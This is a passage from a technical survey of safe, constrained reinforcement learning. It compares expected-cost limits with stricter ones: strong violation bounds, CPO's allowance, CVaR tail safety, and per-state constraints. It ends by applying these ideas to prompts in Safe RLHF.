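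### Algorithms that stop the swings

A year earlier, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had given a first partial answer to the open question in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, OPTAUG-CMDP, adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, so the penalty grows faster than the excess. This removes the tie between the robot's two routes, because one mixture of them is now better than any other choice. Starting from λ = 0.9 with η = 0.01, the robot would choose a mixture with an expected cost of 35 in the first round and one with an expected cost of 25 from then on.

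With high probability, the strong violation of OPTAUG-CMDP grows at most in proportion to √K, which matches the linear programming algorithms. Like OptPess-LP, it needs a policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known amount, and it repeats this policy until its model of the environment is good enough. The quadratic penalty also makes each policy update harder than an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the method loses some of the computational advantage of Lagrangian methods.

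The 2024 algorithm needs no safe policy to start from, although some policy with an expected cost strictly below the budget must exist. It keeps the primal-dual updates, which take little compute, and adds two terms to the Lagrangian. The first rewards randomness in the policy, and the second pulls λ slightly towards zero. In the robot example, giving the first term a weight of 4 stops the robot from jumping from one route to the other at λ = 1. Its probability of taking the fast route instead falls smoothly as λ rises. The expected cost no longer swings, and from the same starting point as before, the first three policies have expected costs of 34.2, 25.8 and 25.0.

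In general, the extra terms also move the solution slightly away from the best policy within the budget, so their weight has to be small when training is long, which slows learning. Müller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over what the agent observes in training, strong violation is at most a constant times K^0.93. The bound on the average excess per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to K^−0.07. Halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a √K bound on strong violation.

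The result can also be read as a bound on the number of unsafe policies. For any tolerance ε, expected cost exceeds the budget by at least ε in at most on the order of K^0.93/ε episodes, so the share of such episodes tends to zero. Müller and colleagues claim safety in most episodes, not all. Without prior knowledge, an agent in an unknown environment can learn that an action is costly only by trying it. OptPess-LP's initial safe policy gives it some of this knowledge.

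Müller and colleagues also tested whether cancellation happens in practice. They used randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, where reward and safety conflicted. The standard primal-dual algorithm's policies kept swinging across the limit, while the new algorithm's policies settled down. The standard algorithm still looked better when judged by net violation. Changing the learning rate affected how often the standard algorithm's policies swung but not how far, as in the robot example. The problems were tiny, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand because the values from their theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The experiments are good evidence that the swings are real, but they do not test the K^0.93 guarantee.

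### Near-constant strong violation

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin to this approach. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for an expected cost of d − mₖ in episode k, where the margin mₖ shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/6). Earlier algorithms used margins to offset the total excess over training, which is enough to control only the net violation. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the possible error in each episode separately, so Zuo and colleagues calculate how fast every source of error shrinks and choose a margin that shrinks no faster.

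With probability at least 1 − δ, the strong violation of FlexDOME is Õ(1), meaning that it grows no faster than some power of log K. In exchange, FlexDOME gives up reward. Its total reward shortfall from the best policy within the budget can grow in proportion to K^(5/6), compared with √K for the linear programming algorithms.

A near-constant bound grows very little with the number of episodes, K, but the constant can be enormous. The margin is so wide at first that there may be no policy that meets the tightened budget, so the main argument begins only at an episode that Zuo and colleagues call C″. For every earlier episode, they assume the largest possible violation, which is H for an episode of H steps. The order of C″ is x³(log x)^(3/2), where x is H³ times a factor that depends on the size of the problem. For five-step episodes, with this factor and all hidden constants set to 1, C″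 is about 21 million episodes, and the assumed strong violation up to that point is about 104 million. Even if every policy in a training run of 10 million episodes were as unsafe as possible, the total would be only 50 million, so the bound rules nothing out for a run of that length. The theorem is therefore informative only when K is large enough, and for realistic problems that may mean a very large K.

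Zuo and colleagues also prove a last-iterate result. After a number of episodes of order ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε), the current policy's expected cost is within the budget, with no error term, and its reward is within order ε of the best possible. As in the 2024 algorithm, some policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget. The designer doesn't need to know that policy, but FlexDOME's upper limit on λ depends on how far below the budget its expected cost is.

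In experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps, strong violation stayed almost flat for FlexDOME while it kept growing for two other primal-dual algorithms. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to make the algorithm learn faster. A shrinking margin worked in these problems, but the theorem does not cover the margin they used.

Research on last iterates continues, mainly because users want to deploy one policy rather than a mixture of thousands. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order ε⁻¹⁴, the rate they derive from the 2024 analysis, to order ε⁻⁶. Making the error ten times smaller then takes about a million times as many episodes, instead of a hundred trillion. Their method also works in some problems with too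 many states to list, but there it adds an error for whatever the policy's simplified form cannot represent. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), a standard primal-dual method again oscillates, while a method based on dual descent converges to zero violation.

### Strong violation is still an average over episodes

Zuo and colleagues motivate strong violation with the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches could do irreversible harm. But strong violation is calculated from each policy's expected cost, so it does not count individual breaches. A policy's low-cost episodes can still offset its high-cost ones, even though one policy's low expected cost cannot offset another policy's violation.

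Suppose the delivery robot's fast route costs exactly 45 every time and its careful route exactly 5. If the robot alternates between the two for 1,000 deliveries, it goes over the budget in 500 of them and has a strong violation of 10,000. If it instead tosses a coin before each delivery to choose the route, it still goes over the budget in about 500, but its strong violation is zero. So when training converges from the alternating policies to the coin toss, the strong violation disappears but about as many deliveries go over the budget.

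### Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithms above come with proofs for small problems. For neural networks, the best-known claim of safety throughout training is about CPO. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose method with guarantees for "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Elsewhere in the paper, they omit "near" and write that it "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". That stronger claim is true of an idealised update that they describe but do not use, because its steps would be too small. The update they do use guarantees only near-constraint satisfaction.

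At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy π and whose estimated cost is within the budget. It does not carry over a penalty weight on cost from one update to the next. The search is difficult because the agent must predict the expected cost of a new policy π′ using only data from π.

The prediction starts from an exact formula. Let J(π) be expected discounted cost, and let the advantage A(s, a) be the extra cost to be expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. Then

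J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × (average of A over the states that π′ visits and the actions that π′ takes)

The states that π′ will visit are unknown, so CPO uses the states that π visits. The bound limits the resulting error in three steps.

1. In any one state, the average advantage of the new policy's actions is at most α in size, where α is the maximum over all states. The error is therefore at most α/(1 − γ) times the difference between the two distributions of visited states, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability.
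2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. A small change in actions can lead the agent to different states, and the effect builds up over the effective length of an episode, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps.
3. CPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a step size δ. By a result known as Pinsker's inequality, the average difference in action probabilities is then at most √(δ/2).

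Multiplying these together gives the bound for the updated policy:

J(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γα/(1 − γ)²

Achiam and colleagues call this a bound on worst-case constraint violation, where the worst case is over the policies the update could return. J(π′) is still an average over episodes, so this is an expected-cost guarantee with an allowance for error.

The allowance is also very large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it is

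√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.01² ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. No policy can therefore have an expected cost above 100, yet the theorem allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by as much as 140. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With those values and the same α, the allowance is about 563 and the largest possible cost is 200.

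The bound is more useful for smaller steps. To bring the allowance down to 1 in the first example, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller if α stayed the same. α also shrinks as the two policies become more alike, so the required reduction in δ is smaller than that. But α is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited, so the agent cannot measure it reliably from its own data.

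The bound also assumes the algorithm solves each update exactly. In practice, CPO replaces the reward and cost functions with linear approximations, estimates them from sampled episodes, and checks the constraint against the same estimates. If no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, it takes a recovery step designed only to lower cost, and the bound doesn't apply to that step. Achiam and colleagues recommend an extra safety margin for these reasons. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

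The experiments support the claim that CPO nearly satisfies its constraint much better than the theorem does. In simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a corridor, CPO brought average cost close to the limit and mostly held it there. A primal-dual method with equivalent policy updates overshot and overcorrected. In one task, its cost stayed near the limit until the simulated four-legged robot learned to run, around the 350th iteration, and then spiked because the method could not raise its penalty on cost fast enough. The curves average five or ten seeds and, in all but one task, include the safety margin in the cost.

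### What the Constrained Policy Optimization bound leaves out

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend the method to a limit on the share of episodes that go over budget. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a cost exceeds a limit using only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a limit ℓ above the mean,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

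If episodes have an average cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 2, at most 3.8% of them can cost 25 or more. The Canary algorithm keeps this upper bound below a chosen share of episodes, as far as it can estimate the mean and variance.

Tangri and Calliess derive a violation bound for Canary similar to the one for CPO, and they acknowledge two weaknesses that both bounds share. Neither bound includes the error from estimating costs and advantages with a limited number of episodes. Both also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, unless the steps shrink to match. Their experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), so the bound does not limit violations by the policies they trained.

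Tangri and Calliess tested CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode that went over a limit and 0 for every other episode, and a budget of 0.02. Meeting the expected-cost constraint would have kept 98% of episodes within the limit. Over the second half of training, the average share of episodes over the limit was 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% in the three tasks, which is 1.5 to 3 times the budget. Canary's shares were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, though it earned much less reward than CPO in two of the tasks. This was a difficult case for CPO because signals that are almost always zero are hard to learn from, but a designer would use this kind of cost for rare accidents.

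### How much excess training produces

Since the available bounds are so loose, the excess during training has to be measured. CRAX, a set of simulated robot tasks that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built to run quickly on graphics processors, includes a measure for this purpose. Let Ĉ(t) be the measured episode cost after t steps of training, and let training run from T₀ to T₁. The cumulative violation is

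(1/(d(T₁ − T₀))) ∫ max{Ĉ(t) − d, 0} dt

This is strong violation, averaged over training and divided by the budget. A value of 0 means measured cost never went over the budget, and a value of 1 means the average excess was as large as the budget. The alternating delivery robot would score 0.4, because its average excess is 10 and its budget is 25. The coin-tossing robot would score about 0, because Ĉ(t) estimates an expected cost.

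Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks, with ten seeds, 500 million training steps and a cost budget of 25. In one task, Humanoid Velocity, a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. All four algorithms were within the budget at the end of training on this task, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of the three was P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the policy breaks the constraint. Its average excess was larger than the budget. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation in nearly every task where any algorithm went over, which a table of final results would not show, though it learned fastest on average.

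All four algorithms went noticeably over the budget in two navigation tasks, Point Push and Point Circle, where the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. None of them did in two other tasks, but those are a poor test of safety because even an algorithm that ignored cost finished within the budget.

PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method, raises its penalty on cost according to the excess over the budget that has built up so far. A variant called PPOPID also reacts to the current excess and to how quickly cost is changing, so it can raise the penalty before the excess builds up and lower it before the policy becomes too cautious. PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either exceeded the budget, but the two differed little at the end of training.

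## How unsafe can single episodes be when the average is within its limit?

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still have single episodes that cost many times the limit. Markov's inequality gives the theoretical extremes, but how trained policies behave has to be measured. Researchers who recorded the cost of every test episode found that some policies met an average limit of 25 but exceeded 25 in about a third of their episodes. For other policies that met the limit, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 76 and 204.

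### Conditional value at risk

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. But its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes (in this paper, the worst tenth), is 100, four times the budget.

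Tetteh and Fleming write this measure with the subscript 0.1, but other researchers count from the opposite end. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the subscript 0.9 for the same worst tenth.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" if its 10% CVaR, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is within the budget. This is stricter than an expected-cost limit, because the worst tenth cannot average less than all episodes. It also keeps the violation rate below 10%, because if a tenth or more of the episodes went over the budget, the worst tenth would average over it too. But a tail-safe policy can still have single episodes that cost ten times the budget. With a budget of 25, if 99 episodes in 100 cost nothing and the other costs 250, the 10% CVaR is exactly 25.

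The mean also limits CVaR. When costs are never negative, the total cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed the total cost of all episodes, so their average cost, the 10% CVaR, is at most ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of 25 can therefore have a 10% CVaR of up to 250.

### Tests of five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a budget of 25. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout of goals and hazards each time. These are the results for Point Goal at its first difficulty level, averaged over three or four training runs per algorithm.

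| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only algorithm here whose mean cost, 19, was within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. Those episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19, so the remaining nine tenths averaged only about 6.

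The other four algorithms exceeded the mean limit, as did all four combinations of algorithm and task that Tetteh and Fleming tested on two harder tasks. These eight failures to meet the target do not show that the target was too weak, because any policy with a mean cost above 25 also has a 10% CVaR above 25.

The two findings are easy to confuse because Tetteh and Fleming summarise the results by saying that the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Both ends of that range come from policies that exceeded the mean limit. The upper end is a CVaR of 455, which is impossible for a policy with a mean cost of 25 or less.

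In a second set of tests, two more policies had an acceptable mean cost but an unsafe tail, both on Point Push, where a robot has to push an object to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a 10% CVaR of 76. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming designed to control the tail, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. This is about the highest CVaR possible with that mean, so nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

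Both methods had a return of about zero on this task, and CPO's return on Point Goal was little better, so nobody would deploy these policies. They show that single episodes can exceed the cost limit while the average stays within it, but they are poor evidence of how a competent policy behaves under an expected-cost limit.

### Competent policies within the limit

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) provide better evidence in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained one version of their agent with an ordinary expected-cost limit of 25 and ran it for 1,000 episodes with each of five seeds. On Point Goal, it had a return of 25.9, similar to the best in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, and a mean cost of 23.7. It exceeded the limit in 35% of episodes, with an average cost of 43.7 in those episodes and about 13 in the rest.

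This violation rate is close to the 33% in the two-action example. The policy often goes moderately over the budget and offsets this with costs below the budget in other episodes, rather than being almost always safe and very occasionally disastrous.

The same limit also allows rare but large overruns. On a harder version of Point Circle, another version of the agent had a mean cost of 4.5 and went over the budget in 0.2% of episodes, or about ten in 5,000. Those episodes had an average cost of 300, twelve times the budget.

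### How often and how far

A violation rate leaves out how far each episode goes over the budget. The two quantities are related by

E[max{C − d, 0}] = P(C > d) × (average excess of the episodes that go over)

The left side is the expected excess per episode, with episodes within the budget counted as zero. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports both the rate and the expected excess. It studies neural networks whose weights stay fixed after training, so they have to adapt to a new task by taking a record of their earlier episodes as input. It compares an existing method, Safe AD, with its own method, A-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier that rises after each episode over the budget.

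In the HalfCheetah environment, a simulated robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit it cannot observe. Kwon and colleagues tested 30 unfamiliar speed limits with three seeds and drew a new budget between 0 and 15 for each deployment of ten episodes. They ran the same test on Ant, a four-legged robot.

| Environment and method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average excess when over | Expected excess |
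|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 13 | 1.99 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 |

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag and Safe AD had about the same mean cost, but A-Lag broke its budget more often. A-Lag's mean cost was lower, but the difference is too small to rely on because A-Lag had the higher cost in one of the three seeds and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. On Ant, A-Lag went over the budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the expected excess was almost the same.

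A low violation rate can be as misleading as a low mean. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tests, on a version of Point Goal with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the cost budget of 25. But the worst ten episodes averaged 116 (the 10% CVaR), so the six over budget must have averaged at least 177.

### When an average is the right limit

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call the standard approach "expectation myopia". They consider it a critical flaw that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe episodes. They are right about collisions, but where only the total matters, as with the delivery robot's electricity, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's Point Goal policy would be acceptable even though it exceeded the budget in 35% of episodes.

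A limit on the worst episodes can even be harmful when cost is unavoidable. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in which a vehicle had to reach a goal and avoid unsafe regions. Every state had a cost, as it would if the cost were fuel, so the vehicle couldn't avoid it by steering around a few places. Two strict methods produced agents so cautious that in some cases they almost never completed the task. One limits CVaR, and the other, Sauté, tracks the remaining budget and penalises the agent once it has run out. Methods with an expected-cost limit did much better.

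Besides its mathematical advantages, expected cost is easier to estimate during training. In a batch of 100 episodes, all 100 are used to estimate the mean, but only the ten worst are averaged to estimate the 10% CVaR. Chemingui and colleagues, despite their criticism, acknowledge that estimates of rare events are unstable during training. Each update changes the policy and therefore the distribution of costs, and successive episodes are not independent.

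SteinGate compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, instead of estimating the tail of the cost distribution directly. The agent trains for reward while the two are close and trains only to reduce cost when they differ too much. But SteinGate treats every cost over the budget as equal to the budget, so with a budget of 25 it cannot distinguish an episode that costs 26 from one that costs 2,600.

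A designer can also use the expected-cost method to enforce a stricter guarantee. Since the 10% CVaR is at most ten times the mean, an expected-cost budget of 2.5 guarantees a 10% CVaR of at most 25. Mestres and colleagues similarly limit the probability of entering an unsafe state. If an episode has n states and the acceptable probability is δ, they assign a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe state and −δ/n to each safe one, and require an expected total of at most zero. The deductions always add up to δ, so this limits the expected number of unsafe states per episode to δ. With discounting, the guarantee is only approximate unless the designer makes the deduction smaller.

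### What happens when the limit is tightened

Defenders of expected-cost limits can also argue that stricter ones reduce performance. Tetteh and Fleming's second experiment seems to support this strongly. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint on Point Goal:

- a learned prediction of whether a violation lies ahead, which decides whether the agent pursues reward or safety
- a record of the remaining budget, with a penalty once it has run out
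- a Lagrange multiplier that responds to an estimate of the cost tail, calculated from the ten most recent training episodes
- a learned estimate of the whole distribution of future cost, with a penalty on its upper part.

In all four cases, return fell towards zero as the constraint became stricter, while the 10% CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The last two kinds also failed this way on Point Button, where CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

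The agents lost the reward without becoming safe, so they did not trade one for the other. A robot that stayed where it was, outside every hazard, would have had no cost, and training did not find even that solution. These methods failed with the settings tested, each with a single seed, but the experiment does not show that a safe tail is incompatible with a high return on this task.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results suggest that the two are compatible on Point Goal. Their stricter constraint requires the expected excess, E[max{C − d, 0}], to be zero. The excess is never negative, so a policy that met this constraint exactly would stay within the budget with probability 1. The agent also keeps track of its remaining budget. The table compares two versions of the agent, both with a budget of 25, that differ only in the constraint.

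| Task | Constraint on | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | expected cost | 27.4 | 24.9 | 37% |
| | expected excess | 23.3 | 1.9 | 0.9% |
| Point Goal, level 2 | expected cost | 15.9 | 24.2 | 37% |
| | expected excess | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.7% |
| Point Push, level 1 | expected cost | 18.4 | 21.0 | 33% |
| | expected excess | 10.8 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| Point Push, level 2 | expected cost | 11.5 | 19.1 | 28% |
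| | expected excess | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.3% |

On the first level of Point Goal, the stricter constraint gave a mean cost of 1.9. The 10% CVaR was therefore at most ten times that, or about 19, which is low enough to be tail-safe by Tetteh and Fleming's definition. The return was only 15% lower than under the expected-cost limit. This result shows that a useful policy with a safe tail exists for this task. We can't infer from it why Tetteh and Fleming's agents failed, because this agent trained for at least three times as many steps and used a different learning method.

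The stricter constraint also reduced return on the other tasks, by 41% on the first level of Point Push and 71% on the second. On the second level of Point Goal, it reduced return by 47% and the tail was still unsafe. Almost a tenth of episodes there exceeded the budget, and their average cost was 57.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that stricter constraints have sometimes improved return in benchmarks that measure only average cost. Any such improvement has to come from training, which doesn't always find the best policy. The stricter constraint cannot raise the best possible return, because every policy that always stays within the budget also does so on average.

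With a budget of zero, constraining expected cost is the same as constraining expected excess, because any nonnegative cost is then entirely in excess of the budget. But the two constraints led to different returns when Moghimi and Ávila Pires used each to train a single agent for a range of budgets, then tested it on Point Goal with a budget of zero. The agent trained on expected excess had a return of 20.6, and the agent trained on expected cost had a return of 1.9.

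### Why locomotion was easier

Tetteh and Fleming obtained much better results on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit and each step over the limit costs 1. OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah, Ant and the one-legged Hopper. On the two-legged Walker2d, it was tail-safe with four of five seeds, and the fifth had a 10% CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2,868 with a CVaR of zero.

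Tetteh and Fleming also achieved safe tails without penalising the worst episodes. They trained a version of OQ-SAC that penalises predicted average cost instead, and it was tail-safe with every seed on both tasks where they tried it. On Hopper, its average return was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method. In a test with one seed, PPO-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on Hopper when they lowered its expected-cost budget from 25 to 5, with a return of 1,319. The same change did not make it tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

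These results favour expected-cost methods but weaken the argument that a stricter limit must greatly reduce reward. A robot that runs slightly below the speed limit loses little reward, whereas one that has to cross a field of hazards may need a long detour.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail when safe, high-return episodes are common. All of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the budget on HalfCheetah, compared with 7% on Point Button. On the second level of Point Goal, its safe episodes had almost no return. This explanation mostly restates the result, because a tail-safe policy must by definition keep more than 90% of its episodes within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern only as an association, and they note that every task on which a method succeeded was a locomotion task.

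The OQ-SAC experiments varied the number of hazards in Point Goal, with one seed per setting, to separate the effect of hazards from that of task type. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the 10% CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The two-hazard run broke the pattern, with a return slightly below zero. More hazards may well make the tail harder to control, but OQ-SAC was not tail-safe even with one hazard.

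## Does the limit hold at every step, from every starting state and for every prompt?

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average over starting states as well as over chance events within each episode, so a policy can meet the limit even if it is unsafe every time it starts from one particular state.

Let V(s) be the expected total cost of an episode that starts in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting there. Then

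E[C] = Σₛ μ(s)V(s)

Suppose a warehouse robot has a cost budget of 5. It starts in an empty aisle in 90% of episodes, where it earns 100 at an expected cost of 1. In the other 10% it starts in a crowded aisle and has two routes. The fast route earns 100 and costs 40 on average, and the careful route earns 60 and costs 4. If the robot always takes the fast route, its expected cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9

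This policy is within the budget, even though its expected cost from the crowded aisle is eight times as high. It is also the best policy under the constraint because it earns 100 from both starts, so the constrained objective does not favor the careful route.

The guarantee allows a higher expected cost from rarer starting states. If costs are never negative, μ(s)V(s) cannot exceed the budget d, so V(s) is at most d/μ(s). This bound is 50 for the crowded aisle and 500 for a state where 1% of episodes start. The guarantee also depends on the mix of starting states. If the warehouse gets busier and 30% of episodes start in the crowded aisle, the same policy's expected cost rises to 12.7.

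### A limit for each starting state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, consider this a fatal flaw in expected-cost constraints. They replace the single limit with one for each starting state:

V(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s

A state is feasible if at least one policy meets the limit from there. A car too close to an obstacle to stop is in an infeasible state. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts 30 metres away, no policy can prevent the collision, so a limit that had to hold from this state would rule out every policy.

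With separate limits, the warehouse robot can take the fast route from the crowded aisle in at most one episode out of 36, and its average reward falls from 100 to about 96. Ma and colleagues prove that, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the separate limits also meets the average one, so the best reward with separate limits cannot be higher. They also prove that, under convexity assumptions, it is at least as high as with the average limit. When all starting states are feasible, this second theorem can therefore apply only where the two rewards are equal, so it does not rule out the robot's loss.

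Ordinary primal-dual methods use one Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, for all states. Feasible actor-critic trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The cost from an infeasible state is always above the limit, so that state's multiplier keeps growing, and a large value suggests that the state is infeasible.

V(s) is still an average over the policy's random choices and the environment's transitions, so episodes from the same starting state can differ widely. The theory also describes an exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

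Ma and colleagues tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks, setting a 10% limit on the share of steps with an unsafe action. They called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that limit.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | Feasible actor-critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
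| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car Goal | Feasible actor-critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

Among the three older algorithms, only PPO-Lagrangian on Car Goal met the limit on average, and 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. Feasible actor-critic had far fewer dangerous episodes, but its average cost was also much lower, which would reduce their number under any kind of limit. A plot of estimated V(s) for a batch of states in Point Button is more direct evidence. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the estimates clustered around the limit, and about half were above it.

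### "State-wise" can still mean on average

Ma and colleagues call their limits "statewise". Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use almost the same word for a limit on the cost of each step. They have in mind rules that an agent must never break, such as a rule that a robot may let go of a glass only over a stable surface. Their formal condition, however, is

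E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ w for every step t

where w is the limit for one step. If dropping the glass costs 1, a robot that drops it with probability 1% at some step has an expected cost of 0.01 there, and meets any limit of 0.01 or more.

A separate constraint for every step would be too hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues limit the expected maximum instead:

E[maxₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ w

The agent tracks the highest step cost so far. Whenever a step costs more, the algorithm counts the increase as a new cost. These increases add up to the maximum step cost, so methods designed for total cost still work after some changes.

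Zhao and colleagues present the second condition as a rewriting of the first, but it is stricter. Suppose every 100-step episode has exactly one unsafe step, with a cost of 1, at a random time. The expected cost of each step is 0.01, but the expected maximum cost is 1. The stricter condition still averages over episodes and starting states, so with w = 0.1, one episode in ten can contain a step that costs 1.

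In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues claim a bound on "worst-case safety violation", but their theorem bounds the expected maximum. In their conclusion, they call their results "valid only in expectation" and warn that violations remain possible in deployment. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024), aims for a high-probability guarantee instead.

The experiments used a limit of zero, and the algorithm came close to it. In a navigation task with eight hazards, the expected maximum was between 0.01 and 0.05 during training. With a simulated humanoid, the algorithm had the lowest cost per step of all the methods but a higher cost per episode than several of them, because it took longer detours around hazards.

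### From starting states to prompts

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, the model is the policy, and each token (a word or part of a word) it adds to its response is an action. An average over starting states is therefore an average over prompts. This average is a poor fit for public use because users choose their own prompts. Someone who finds a prompt that reliably produces a harmful answer can send it as often as they like, even if it was rare in training.

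Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a second learned scorer, the cost model. Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they also rank responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. The cost model learns from these labels and rankings to give unsafe responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

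Let C(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Dai and colleagues start from a limit on every response:

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model can give

They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they train the model under a weaker constraint:

E[C(x, y)] + m ≤ 0

The average covers the training prompts and the model's responses, and the designer sets the margin m. Dai and colleagues introduce the margin to control how likely harmful responses are, but it does so only weakly because scores can be negative. If scores range from −20 to 20 and the margin is 10, almost half of all responses can be slightly unsafe, as long as the rest score −20.

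The trained model was much safer than the constraint requires. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of its responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. The constraint applies only to the cost model's score, not to these human judgments. The final round's cost model classified about 86% of labelled responses correctly.

The constraint also does not extend to prompts outside the training distribution. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data had missed. The evaluation included a held-out tenth of these prompts, so the 2.45% figure covers attacks similar to those in training, but not attacks nobody had tried.

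### Safety compensation

A limit on the average lets a safe answer offset an unsafe one, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is unsafe.

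Their remedy is to set negative scores to zero before averaging:

E[max{C(x, y), 0}] = 0

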